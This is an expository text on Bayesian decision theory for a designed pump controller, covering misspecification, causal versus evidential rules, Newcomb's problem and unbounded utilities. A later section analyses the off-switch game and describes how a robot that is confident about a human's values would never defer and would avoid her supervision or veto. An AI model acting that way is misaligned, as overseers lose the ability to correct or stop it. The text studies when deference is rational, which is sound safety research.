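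The pump controller has no such substitutes. Suppose the valve has a hairline crack, which makes the sensor raise an alarm 30% of the time, while the controller allows only for "cracked", with alarms 80% of the time, and "sound", with 10%. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Per reading, this is

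- for "cracked": 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58
- for "sound": 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.15

"Sound" is the nearer theory. After 30 readings with 9 alarms, the controller's credence in "cracked" has fallen from 0.1 to about three in ten million. Relative entropy measures closeness in prediction and doesn't account for the stakes. If running the pump with a hairline crack is worth −50, the controller runs it and takes that loss every time, while nearly certain of a gain of 10. If the true alarm rate were about 0.42, the two theories would be equally near, and the posterior would keep moving between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

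The posterior doesn't show whether the space is missing a theory, because conditioning only compares the theories in the space with one another. Calculating how probable the data are under a single theory can reveal this. If the valve were sound, the probability of 9 or more alarms in 30 readings would be about 1 in 500. An engineer who saw this would look for a third possibility.

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed including a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", in the space from the start, but this hypothesis makes no predictions of its own. Suppose the designer moves 0.01 of credence from "sound" to the catch-all and arbitrarily assumes that it makes alarms and "ok" equally likely. After 100 readings with 30 alarms, the controller's credence in the catch-all is 0.93. If the designer had assumed an alarm rate of 0.9 instead, the same readings would have reduced it almost to 0.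 Even a high credence in the catch-all doesn't determine what running the pump is worth, so the designer must attach a default action to it, such as stopping the pump and calling an engineer.

If nobody reserved credence for unforeseen possibilities, the system must change its space when one comes up, and conditionalization doesn't cover this. Under reverse Bayesianism, a rule Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between its credences in the old ones. If the controller gives "hairline crack" a credence of 0.05, its credences in "cracked" and "sound" fall from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.095 and 0.855, keeping the ratio at 1:9.

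The rule doesn't determine the 0.05, and it requires the designer to know how the new possibility relates to the old ones. If "sound" had always covered valves with hairline cracks, the whole 0.05 should come out of "sound", which falls to 0.85 while the other probability stays at 0.10. Anna Mahtani has argued, as have Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that becoming aware of a possibility can also change the ratios between the old probabilities. A controller that learns that hairline cracks exist and tend to grow may have reason to raise the probability of full cracks relative to that of sound valves.

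### Certainty of one's own convergence

A theorem of Paul Lévy implies that an agent with a countably additive prior gives probability 1 to its credence in any event approaching 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, as readings accumulate. In 2013 Gordon Belot objected that this requires Bayesians to be certain that they will converge to the truth, even on questions where failure is in one sense typical.

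For example, suppose a controller estimates whether a sensor's alarms will eventually stop for good. It assigns credence 1/2 to the readings being fair coin tosses between "alarm" and "ok" forever, and credence 1/2 to their being such tosses for the first N readings and "ok" from then on, where N = n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Now suppose the alarms continue forever, at readings 1, 7, 19, 43 and so on, each at twice the previous position plus 5. Just before each alarm after the first, the controller's credence that the alarms will stop is 0.91. Each of those alarms lowers it to below 0.01, so the credence never converges.

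The controller gives probability 0 to the set of sequences on which its credence fails to converge. But whatever has happened so far, some continuation takes the credence above 0.9, and a further one takes it below 0.1. So the sequences on which its credence does converge form a meager set, which is "negligible" in a standard topological sense. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

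Jessi Cisewski and colleagues reply that topological size is a poor guide to credence. In the topological sense, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no limiting frequency of heads, so a prior that followed topology would have to assign extreme probabilities to claims about frequencies. Adam Elga points out that the certainty of convergence depends on countable additivity, and that an agent whose prior is only finitely additive can doubt that its credences will converge. But such an agent gives up conglomerability, and so loses the assurance that acting on each reading yields the best policy. Brian Weatherson responds by representing a modest agent with many measures instead of one.

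The theorem makes convergence certain only according to the agent's own prior, so a designer who doubts that prior can also doubt the convergence. Even an agent with a dogmatic prior does well when judged by that prior.

### Chances as a constraint on the prior

So far, the only restriction on the weights is that they be positive. The Principal Principle restricts the credences a prior assigns conditional on a theory of chance being true, by requiring that the initial credence in an event, given its chance, equal that chance.

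In an example from Lewis, someone has credence 0.27 that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, credence 0.22 that it is 35%, and credence 0.51 that it is 80%. By Lewis's Principal Principle, their credence in heads must then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. This is a mixture in which the three chances are the theories. The principle fixes the credence in heads under each theory but not the weights. Someone whose prior puts all its weight on a single chance cannot learn from frequencies. If they are certain that the chance of heads is 50%, they must keep a credence of 0.5 in heads for the next toss, even after seeing 86 heads in 100 tosses.

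Belot shows that the principle can be impossible to satisfy. He considers theories on which the chances in a world are nothing over and above the pattern of events in it, as Lewis himself held. In one of his simple examples, every endless sequence that a program can print is its own law, so each of its symbols had chance 1. A prior that gives weight to all these laws must give each such sequence a positive probability. No computable prior can do this, because a program can then print the sequence that always takes the symbol the prior makes less probable. The probability of that sequence at least halves with every symbol, so it is 0.

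Belot finds that none of his five simple theories of chance allows a computable prior that satisfies his weak version of the principle. Anyone who accepts both the principle and this view of chance must therefore find a better theory of chance or explain how rationality can require something no computable agent can do.

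## How the system's own actions enter the measure

A measure on whole histories covers the controller's actions as well as the valve and the sensor, so "the controller runs the pump" is an event with a probability. To compute an expected utility, the controller needs P(ω | E, a), the probability of each history ω given its evidence E and an action a that it is only considering. But the measure doesn't determine what this probability should be.

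Suppose all cracks come from a hidden electrical fault, which also disturbs the controller's circuits and makes it five times as likely to choose "run". After an "ok" reading, the controller runs the pump with probability 0.5 if the valve is cracked and 0.1 if it is sound. Multiplying these figures by the probabilities of the two "ok" rows in the original table gives:

| Valve, after "ok" | Pump runs | Pump stops |
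|---|---|---|
| cracked | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 |
| sound | 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729 |

The credence in a crack is 0.010/0.091 = 0.110 given that the pump runs and 0.010/0.739 = 0.014 given that it stops.

Now suppose there is no fault, but running the pump strains the valve. After an "ok", 11.0% of valves crack if the pump runs and 1.4% crack if it doesn't, and the controller runs the pump 11% of the time for reasons unrelated to the valve. These figures produce the same table. Yet stopping the pump protects the valve in this plant and makes no difference in the plant with the fault. The table shows how often cracks occur when the pump runs, but not whether running the pump causes them.

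### Three probabilities for one action

Savage's theory starts with a separate measure Pₐ for each action a. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

Σ Pₐ(e) × u(e),

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e. This works when the designer already knows what each action would lead to, as in the original pump problem. In the plant with the fault, it is unclear whether P_run should give a crack 0.024 or 0.110.

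Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compare two ways to fill this gap. They use a causal graph in which a hidden state s influences both the action and the percept, and the action also influences the percept:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, as on any other evidence:

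P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a).

Causal decision theory intervenes on the action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator deletes the factor P(a | s) from the product and sets a to the chosen action wherever else it appears. This removes the hidden state's influence on the action and leaves

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s).

Both sums run over the hidden states. The formulas differ only in the credence they give to the hidden state, P(s | a) or P(s). After an "ok" in the plant with the fault, the results are:

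| Rule | Credence in a crack when considering "run" | Value of running | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.110 | −2.1 | stop |
| Causal | 0.024 | 7.35 | run |

The two credences lie on opposite sides of the 1/11 threshold. If running itself cracked the valves, the graph would have an arrow from the action to the valve, and both rules would value running at −2.1.

Defenders of the causal rule usually argue that an action under an agent's control shouldn't change the agent's beliefs about things the action doesn't affect. Defenders of the evidential rule answer that an action is evidence about hidden states if it is more likely in some of them than in others, regardless of the causal relationship. Savage's formula gives the evidential rule when Pₐ is P(· | a) and the causal rule when Pₐ is P(· | do(a)), so the formula is not a reason to prefer either one.

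The causal rule also requires the designer to decide what belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeler can merge all the hidden states into one and treat the remaining uncertainty as randomness in the percepts. This leaves the probabilities of actions and percepts unchanged, so the evidential rule gives the same answers as before. But the causal rule now agrees with it, because only one hidden state remains and there is no uncertainty about which state is the true one. They know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes decision theorists more broadly for treating causal diagrams as heuristic aids instead of formal mathematical objects.

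### Newcomb's problem

Critics of the causal rule usually cite Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. Let ε be the predictor's probability of error, and suppose the agent initially thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty.

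| Choice | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000 | $501,000 |

With an error rate ε of 1%, the evidential value is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. The evidential rule favors taking only the closed box whenever ε is below 0.4995, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. The causal rule favors taking both boxes by $1,000, whatever the prior.

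Two-boxers argue that the predictor has already made its prediction, so the choice cannot change what the closed box contains. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. A friend who could see inside it would recommend taking both, whatever she saw. One-boxers reply that people who follow this advice predictably get about $1,000, while those who ignore it get about $1,000,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that someone who leaves with $1,000 could never have got $1,000,000 because the closed box was already empty.

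In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4% favored taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favored taking one. James Joyce, who devised the accuracy argument for probabilistic credences, wrote in 1999 that he was convinced causal decision theory was right about this case, but *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* notes that he gave no formal reason. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that both causal and evidential decision theory misrepresent the problem's causal structure.

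Everitt and colleagues argue that problems of this kind are fairly common. They require only that P(s | a) differ from P(s) for some state s that the action a doesn't affect. An employer who predicts whether an employee is trustworthy creates such a dependence, and someone who can read an AI system's source code may create a much stronger one.

The evidential rule has its own difficult case. Suppose half of all people carry a parasite that makes them want to pet cats. Carriers pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1, and having the parasite is worth −10. Under the evidential rule, petting has a value of −7 and not petting −2, so the rule recommends not petting. Under the causal rule, the values are −4 and −5, so the rule recommends petting. This seems right, since not petting doesn't remove the parasite. The plant with the fault has the same structure.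 Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much utility its users get. By that standard, the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and pet the kitten, so the causal rule fails the first test and the evidential rule fails the second. Two-boxers would reject the standard for the same reason they give for taking both boxes.

Defenders of the evidential rule answer the parasite case with the tickle defense, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. A parasite or fault has to influence the choice through something, such as an urge, and an agent who notices the urge has already learned what the choice would reveal. Suppose the fault acts only through a register in the controller's memory. The register leans toward "run" with probability 0.5 if the valve is cracked and 0.1 if it is sound. If the controller reads the register after an "ok", its credence in a crack becomes 0.110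 if the register leans toward "run" and 0.014 if not. Its choice then provides no further evidence, so under both rules the controller stops the pump in the first case and runs it in the second. The defense works only if the agent can observe whatever influences its choice. It also creates a problem for one-boxers, because if an agent could observe everything the predictor relied on, its choice would provide no further evidence about the closed box, and under the evidential rule it would take both boxes.

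### Decisions in sequence

For an agent that acts repeatedly, Everitt and colleagues find two natural versions of the evidential rule and one of the causal rule. Let μ be the agent's model, h the history so far, π its policy, and m the last step it cares about. The rules use different probabilities for the next percept e after an action a:

| Rule | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(e \| h, a) |
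| Policy-evidential | μ(e \| h, a, and later actions follow π through step m) |
| Causal | μ(e \| h, do(a)) |

An action-evidential agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. The causal rule has only one version because intervening on later actions provides no evidence about the hidden state, and later actions can't affect the next percept.

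Under all three rules, past actions count as evidence. The causal controller uses a credence of 0.024 in a crack when it decides to run the pump. After it runs the pump, that credence rises to 0.110, a rise it could have predicted while it was choosing.

Everitt and colleagues extend the parasite example to separate the two evidential rules. The agent can first give up 4 units of utility to see a doctor, who cures it of the parasite. If it doesn't see the doctor, it may meet a kitten. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values staying away at −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor.

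This result depends on an idle action in the model. Infected agents usually meet no kitten, but the model still gives them a second action, which has no effect. The plan specifies this action too, and the model gives it a probability of 1/2, so conditioning on the plan halves the weight of the histories in which the agent is sick and meets no kitten. Without the idle action, the policy-evidential value of staying away is −5.1, and both agents see the doctor. A policy-evidential agent's credences can thus depend on how the designer models actions that have no effect.

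Evidential agents may also refuse free information. In another variant, the agent can look inside the closed box before choosing. After looking, an evidential agent would take both boxes, because its choice would no longer be evidence about their contents. It values looking at $501,000 and taking one box without looking at $990,000, so it doesn't look. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because its proof uses the same probabilities for what the agent might observe whichever act it chooses, while an evidential agent's credence that the box is full depends on its choice.

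A causal agent may pay to restrict its own later choices. Suppose that before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that imposes a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs, takes one box, and expects $700,000 instead of $501,000. The evidential agent doesn't need the contract because it intends to take one box anyway.

### Actions and policies with probability zero

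The evidential rule divides by the probability of the action, so the evidential value of an action with probability 0 is undefined. If a controller is certain that it will stop after an alarm, it can't use the rule to evaluate running after one. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give every action positive probability in every hidden state, which they acknowledge conflicts with their assumption that the agent follows a deterministic policy. The causal formula doesn't divide by the action's probability, because the graph specifies P(e | s, a) directly.

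Giving an action a tiny positive probability makes its evidential value defined, but not necessarily useful. Suppose the controller would run the pump after an alarm only if a power surge had corrupted its memory. Running the pump would then be strong evidence of a surge, so the controller would evaluate that action on the assumption that a surge had just occurred.

Conditioning on a policy for an endless future is harder. Suppose the model gives the agent a 1% chance each day of departing from a policy π. The probability that it never departs is then 0, so the ratio formula is undefined for the event "the agent follows π". The probability is positive only if the daily chances shrink fast enough, so the model must become ever more certain that the agent will follow π. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent a finite lifetime. Converting third-person hypotheses to first-person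 ones also conditions on the agent's policy, so it faces the same problem.

### Can an agent have credences about its own choice?

Some philosophers deny that an agent has any credence in an action while it is deciding whether to take it. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's acts. One reason is that betting prices don't measure such probabilities. For the original pump after an "ok", running is worth 7.35 and stopping 0. The controller would pay up to 10 for a bet that pays 10 if it runs, since it can run and collect. It would also pay up to 2.65 for a bet that pays 10 if it stops, since it could then stop and collect 10, which is 2.65 more than running is worth. Per unit of payout, these prices are 1 and 0.265, which sum to more than 1. The second price also depends on the size of the bet, since the controller would pay nothing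 for a bet that paid only 5 if it stopped.

Isaac Levi gave a different argument. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally, and can work out which option is rational, must give every other option probability 0. But an option it is certain not to take is no longer open to it, so it has nothing left to decide. Levi concluded that an agent cannot predict its own choice while deliberating about it.

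Joyce and others have defended credences about one's own actions. A bet on one's own action changes the incentive to take it, so the price an agent accepts may reveal nothing about its beliefs. An agent may also be free to take an option that it is sure it won't take. And until it finishes calculating, it can be uncertain of the result. Whether a designed system should have such credences is partly an engineering question. A program can compute a probability for its next action in the same way as for its next percept, but the designer still has to decide whether the program should use that probability in choosing the action.

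The causal rule may need these credences too, because the probability it gives a hidden state is an average over the agent's possible actions:

P(s) = Σ P(a) × P(s | a).

In the plant with the fault, the controller's credence of 0.024 in a crack assumes an 11% chance that it will run the pump. If it becomes convinced that it will run the pump, its credence in a crack rises to 0.110, and the causal rule favors stopping. If it becomes convinced that it will stop, the credence falls to 0.014, and the rule favors running. The controller is indifferent only when it gives running a probability of about 0.80. The best-known example of this instability is Death in Damascus, in which a man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death is probably waiting in whichever one he picks. Everitt and colleagues' formula avoids the instability by keeping the model's probability for the action fixed while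 the agent deliberates.

### Acts as events like any other

Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which acts are events, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its main theorem. Savage keeps acts, states and outcomes separate, and gives probabilities only to sets of states. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, every event A with positive probability has both a probability and a value, V(A), which is the average value of its histories weighted by P(ω | A). If A and B have no history in common,

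V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Under the evidential rule, an act is an event that the agent can make true, and the agent chooses the act with the highest value. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, states the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." He defends the theory partly because it treats an agent's decision-making as no less subject to outside influence than its digestion. The framework also avoids a strange requirement of Savage's theory, that the agent rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that gives a safe run even if the valve is cracked.

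Bolker's theorem starts from preferences among events. One of its conditions is that if A and B have no history in common and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. Preferences that meet all the conditions fit some probability measure and some values, but they usually don't determine either uniquely. For example, under the policy "run on ok, stop on alarm", two agents could have these probabilities and values:

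| Event | First agent: probability, value | Second agent: probability, value |
|---|---|---|
| pump runs, valve cracked | 0.020, −100 | 0.0094, −213 |
| pump runs, valve sound | 0.810, 10 | 0.826, 9.8 |
| pump stops | 0.170, 0 | 0.165, 0 |

Both agents rank these events, and every combination of them, in the same order, although the second thinks a run with a cracked valve is less than half as likely as the first does. The theorem fixes a unique measure only if values have no upper or lower limit. Ahmed also questions whether the conditions concern behavior alone, since an agent may prefer to learn that the valve is sound but can't choose to make it sound.

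### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent that treats its own actions as events to predict. Each of the agent's theories, called a "universe", gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. A mixture ρ of these theories provides a self-model, ρ(a | h), and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a). The agent updates the theories' weights on its own actions as well as its percepts, and plans with the action-evidential rule. The paper's reasons for choosing this rule are that it allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and that it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

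The rule again requires every action to have positive probability after every history, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. Giving any prior weight to a theory in which actions and percepts are completely random satisfies this condition. If ρ also gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions of the agent's actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities.

These agents differ from ordinary Bayesian agents only if the prior links their own policies to their environments. If the prior weight of each universe is the weight of its policy multiplied by the weight of its environment, the agent learns nothing about the environment from its own actions, and the paper proves that it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Such a link can arise when the environment contains another agent built from the same base model.

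The paper illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are identical agents that consider only the current round. Each starts with credence α that the other is a copy, meaning that it uses the same policy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a common pool. If an agent's current credence that the other is a copy is c, cooperating has an expected payoff 2c − 1 higher than defecting, so the agent cooperates once c exceeds 1/2.

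If α is 0.1, the odds that the other agent is a copy start at 1:9, and both agents defect. Two copies always make the same move, but independent agents match only by coincidence, so each round of mutual defection raises the odds. If half the remaining policies in the pool defect in each round, the odds double each time and reach 16:9 after four rounds, and the agents cooperate from the fifth round on. Whether they cooperate depends on their priors, because if at least a ninth of the pool by weight always defects against a defector, the odds never exceed 1:1 and the agents defect forever.

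An ordinary agent may give credence α to the theory that its environment copies its action. It then starts to cooperate under the same condition on α, but because it believes that its choice causes the other player's. That belief is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it. The same problem arose with the two plants that had the same table.

The paper's main theorem for repeated games is that agents that meet both conditions on ρ come arbitrarily close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and its beliefs about what will actually happen are correct. If they all use the same mixture, their behavior also approaches an equilibrium in which they agree on what would follow from actions they don't take.

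The paper shows that the conditions can hold by proving that a reflective universal inductor exists. This inductor is a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions, so the programs can model agents that use the inductor to make predictions.

The guarantee weakens when agents must also learn which rewards their actions bring. The paper proves that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which those policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium. Such beliefs can come from a dogmatic prior, as they did for the controller that never started its pump.

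## From credences to a choice: expected value and limits on the probability of harm

Whichever rule supplies P(ω | E, a), the controller still has to average the values with these probabilities and pick the action with the highest average. With eight histories and two actions, this always works. In a larger model, "maximize expected utility" names an action only under three conditions:

- The value u is measurable, meaning that for every number c, the histories worth more than c form an event.
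- Each action has a finite expected value.
- Some action reaches the highest expected value.

### How each condition can fail

A bet that pays 1 if an endless run of coin tosses falls in the set V has no expected value, because V has no probability. A more practical problem arises when F contains too few events. Suppose F contains only events about readings and actions. The set of histories with a cracked valve is then not an event, so a utility of −100 for running with a crack isn't measurable. Before computing an expected utility, the controller would have to extend P to events about the valve, and the two models with swapped labels show that different extensions can fit the same readings.

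The best-known example that fails the second condition is the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. Each n contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, although every possible payoff is finite. A one-in-a-million chance to play also has infinite expected value, so if running the pump gave the controller that chance and stopping it gave a one-in-two chance to play, the rule could not rank the two actions.

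In a variant that Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. They add up to about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can give any total, and a set of histories has no particular order. The expected value is therefore undefined.

Peter de Blanc showed in 2007 that an agent that gives weight to every computable hypothesis faces this problem in every decision. If its utility function is computable, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded. A simplified version of the argument uses Solomonoff's weights. For each n, some program reproduces all the evidence so far and then, whatever the agent does, searches for an outcome with utility of at least 2ⁿ, positive or negative, and brings it about. The program needs about 2 log₂ n bits to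 specify n and a fixed number c of bits for everything else, so its weight is about 1/(2ᶜn²). Its contribution to the expected utility is at least 2ⁿ/(2ᶜn²) in absolute value, which grows without limit as n increases. Even with c = 100, the program for n = 130 contributes about 64,000. More evidence doesn't help, because there are programs of this kind that fit whatever the agent has seen.

The third condition can fail in a single decision. Suppose a pump earns more at higher pressure but bursts at 10 bar. A setting of 9.99 bar is better than 9.9, and 9.999 is better still, so no setting is best. Limiting the choice to a finite list of settings would solve this, as would accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the upper limit.

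### Bounds, discounts and horizons

Designers usually make the expected value finite by bounding the utility function, discounting later rewards, or ignoring everything after a fixed date. To compare these methods, suppose the St Petersburg game takes one toss a day and pays 2ⁿ on day n, the day of the first head. A second game pays 3ⁿ instead.

| Repair | Expected value, paying 2ⁿ | Expected value, paying 3ⁿ |
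|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | infinite |
| utility capped at 2²⁰ | 21 | 642 |
| each day counts 0.99 times the day before | 99 | infinite |
| nothing counts after day 20 | 20 | 9,973 |

Discounting fails for the second game because each day the expected payment grows by half and the discount removes only 1%. A horizon works for both games, but only because each day has a single possible payment. A horizon would not help if the agent could win an unbounded amount in one day, as it can under a universal prior with an unbounded utility function.

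A bound on the utility of whole histories keeps expected utility finite under every probability measure, but it doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Suppose a theory with a weight of one in a billion predicts that running the pump will bring the maximum utility. If the bound is 10¹², this theory adds 1,000 to the value of running the pump, far more than the 7.35 at stake after an "ok". If the bound is 1,000, it adds only a millionth. A low bound also limits the risks an agent will take when it is already near the maximum. An agent that is sure of 90 out of a possible 100 will refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of leaving it with 0, whatever the prize.

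The other two repairs, discounting and a finite horizon, make the agent neglect the future. At a daily discount of 0.99, a loss of 100 in ten years counts as about 10⁻¹⁴ today. A controller with a fixed horizon will strain the valve on the last day of that horizon if the crack won't appear until the next morning. But a finite horizon with finitely many actions and percepts leaves only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must be best. Cohen and Hutter get a best policy without a horizon by combining discounting, rewards between 0 and 1, and finite sets of actions and percepts.

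### When the value itself is uncertain

The utility function can itself be a random variable on the same space, as it was for the designer who gave credence 0.9 to a cost of 100 for running with a crack and 0.1 to a cost of 1,000. A controller with the same credences uses the average cost, 190, which lowers the credence in a crack at which it stops from 0.091 to 0.05. If the controller can learn nothing more about the cost, it behaves exactly like one that is certain the cost is 190.

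Uncertainty about the cost matters once the controller can ask an engineer who knows it. After an "ok", running is worth 7.35 if the cost is 100 and −14.3 if it is 1,000, or 5.2 on average. If the controller asks first, it will run in the first case and stop in the second, which is worth 0.9 × 7.35 = 6.6 on average. Deferring to the engineer is worth an extra 1.4. Good's theorem applies here again, with the engineer's decision as the free reading.

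The calculation assumes that the two utility functions share a scale. Preferences alone don't determine that scale, because doubling every value in one function doesn't affect any choice made under it but does change the average of the two functions.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* analyzes the general case with a version of the off-switch game in which the robot has learned something about the human's utility function from her past choices. The robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to her. Its only aim is to maximize her utility, but she may misjudge that utility, and the paper models her error as normally distributed noise.

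Suppose the robot expects the proposal to be worth m more to her than doing nothing, with a standard deviation of s, and her error in judging the difference has a standard deviation of e. With k = √(s² + e²), deferring is worth

m Φ(m/k) + (s²/k) φ(m/k)

more than doing nothing, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. The table takes m = 1, so acting immediately is worth 1.

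| Robot's uncertainty, s | Deferring to a human who makes no errors | Deferring to a human with e = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 1.28 |

Deferring to a human who makes no errors is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain. If the human makes errors and the robot is certain, deferring is never optimal. If the human makes errors and the robot is uncertain, the better choice depends on how error-prone she is and how uncertain the robot is. The paper concludes that a robot must represent its uncertainty to accept supervision from a fallible human. In 1,000 simulated cases, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot that used a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots using three methods that approximated the full posterior made similar decisions, and all of them deferred in some cases.

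Asking may also reduce expected value. If each question reduces it by 0.5, deferring is still justified only when the human makes no errors and the robot is the most uncertain one in the table. A robot with no uncertainty would never ask, even if the human made no errors. The paper therefore advises people who value their supervisory role not to penalize the robot for sending messages.

This kind of deference weakens as the robot learns, because each observed preference reduces s. It also depends on the robot's prior. If the prior excludes the human's real utility function, the robot may become confident in a wrong one and assign no value to her veto.

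Her choices can also look like mistakes if she cares about output and safety but has no fixed exchange rate between them. Suppose running the pump gains 2 in output and loses 1 in safety. If someone forces her to choose, she gives output a weight that varies around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she runs the pump whenever the weight exceeds 1/3. She will run it about three times in four. This variation looks like noise to the robot, so if it is certain of her values, it will avoid her supervision even though she has made no mistake.

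The paper proposes letting her answer that the options are incomparable. The robot then keeps a separate value for each of her concerns and prefers one option to another only if the first dominates the second. No option then dominates deferring to a human who makes no errors. However, expected utility may no longer determine a single action, since neither running nor stopping the pump dominates the other. When developers collect human preference data to train language models, they usually require people to choose between options, which the paper regards as a basic flaw.

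The same paper considers an instruction to shut down that should outweigh any amount of other work. A finite bonus for complying can be outweighed if enough tasks are at stake. An infinite bonus has the same problem as the St Petersburg game, because two ways of complying would both have infinite value even if one served the human's other aims much better. A lexicographic utility avoids this by ranking options on compliance first and comparing them on the task only when they are equal on compliance.

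That ordering works for a clear instruction with predictable results, but it works badly when harm is uncertain. If avoiding a run with a cracked valve had absolute priority, the controller would never run the pump, because its credence in a crack never reaches 0. The paper makes the same point about driving, which always carries some risk of killing someone. A designer can instead set a maximum acceptable probability of harm, so that safety constrains the controller without stopping it altogether.

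### Capping the probability of harm

The simplest such rule picks the action with the highest expected utility among those whose probability of harm is at most C, and takes a default action if none qualifies. In the pump example, harm means running the pump with a cracked valve. After an "ok", running the pump has a 0.024 probability of harm, so the rule allows it if C is 0.05 but not if C is 0.02, even though its expected utility is 7.35.

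Expected utility still matters when there is a cap on the probability of harm, because the cap doesn't depend on how bad the excluded outcomes are. Value-at-risk, the highest value an agent can guarantee with a chosen probability, has the same limitation. Simeone proves that maximizing it is equivalent to planning for the worst state within a suitably chosen set that has that probability. After an "ok", the controller can guarantee 10 with 95% probability by running, because the set containing only "sound" has probability 0.976. The guaranteed value would still be 10 if a crack meant a loss of 1,000, but the expected value of running would fall to −14.3.

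There is also the question of which probability to cap. Suppose the controller has two theories about an action. One has posterior weight 0.97 and gives harm a probability of 0.001. The other has weight 0.03 and gives it 0.5. The average is

0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.016,

which passes a limit of 0.05. The average is the controller's own credence in harm, and it is the right number for an expected utility. But if the second theory is true, the action causes harm half the time. A designer who wants a limit that holds under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is, can reject any action that some sufficiently plausible theory considers too dangerous. If 0.03 counts as sufficiently plausible, that rule compares 0.5 with the limit and rejects the action.

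### A bound that covers the true theory

Bengio and colleagues gave conditions in 2024 under which such a rule works. In the easier case, observations are independent and come from the same distribution. If the true theory has positive prior weight and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1. The rule uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the example, the products are 0.00097 and 0.015, so it picks the second theory. From some point on, the chosen theory's probability of harm will be at least as high as the true probability, but the controller cannot detect when it has reached that point.

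An agent that learns while it acts changes its own data, so the main result drops the assumption of independence. It starts from the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight,

Wₜ = 1 / P(true theory | z₁ … zₜ).

W (the reciprocal of the true theory's weight) is a supermartingale under the true theory, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. Suppose the pump's valve is sound, so that the true theory starts with weight 0.9 and W starts at 1.111. An "ok", which has probability 0.9, raises the weight to 0.976, and an alarm, which has probability 0.1, lowers it to 0.529. The expected value of W after one reading is 0.9/0.976 + 0.1/0.529 = 1.111, the same as before. In general, the true probability of each observation cancels, leaving the sum of the mixture's probabilities divided by the old weight. The mixture's probabilities sum to at most 1, so the expected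 value of W is at most its old value.

Ville's inequality holds for any fraction δ, including the hundredth used earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior value.

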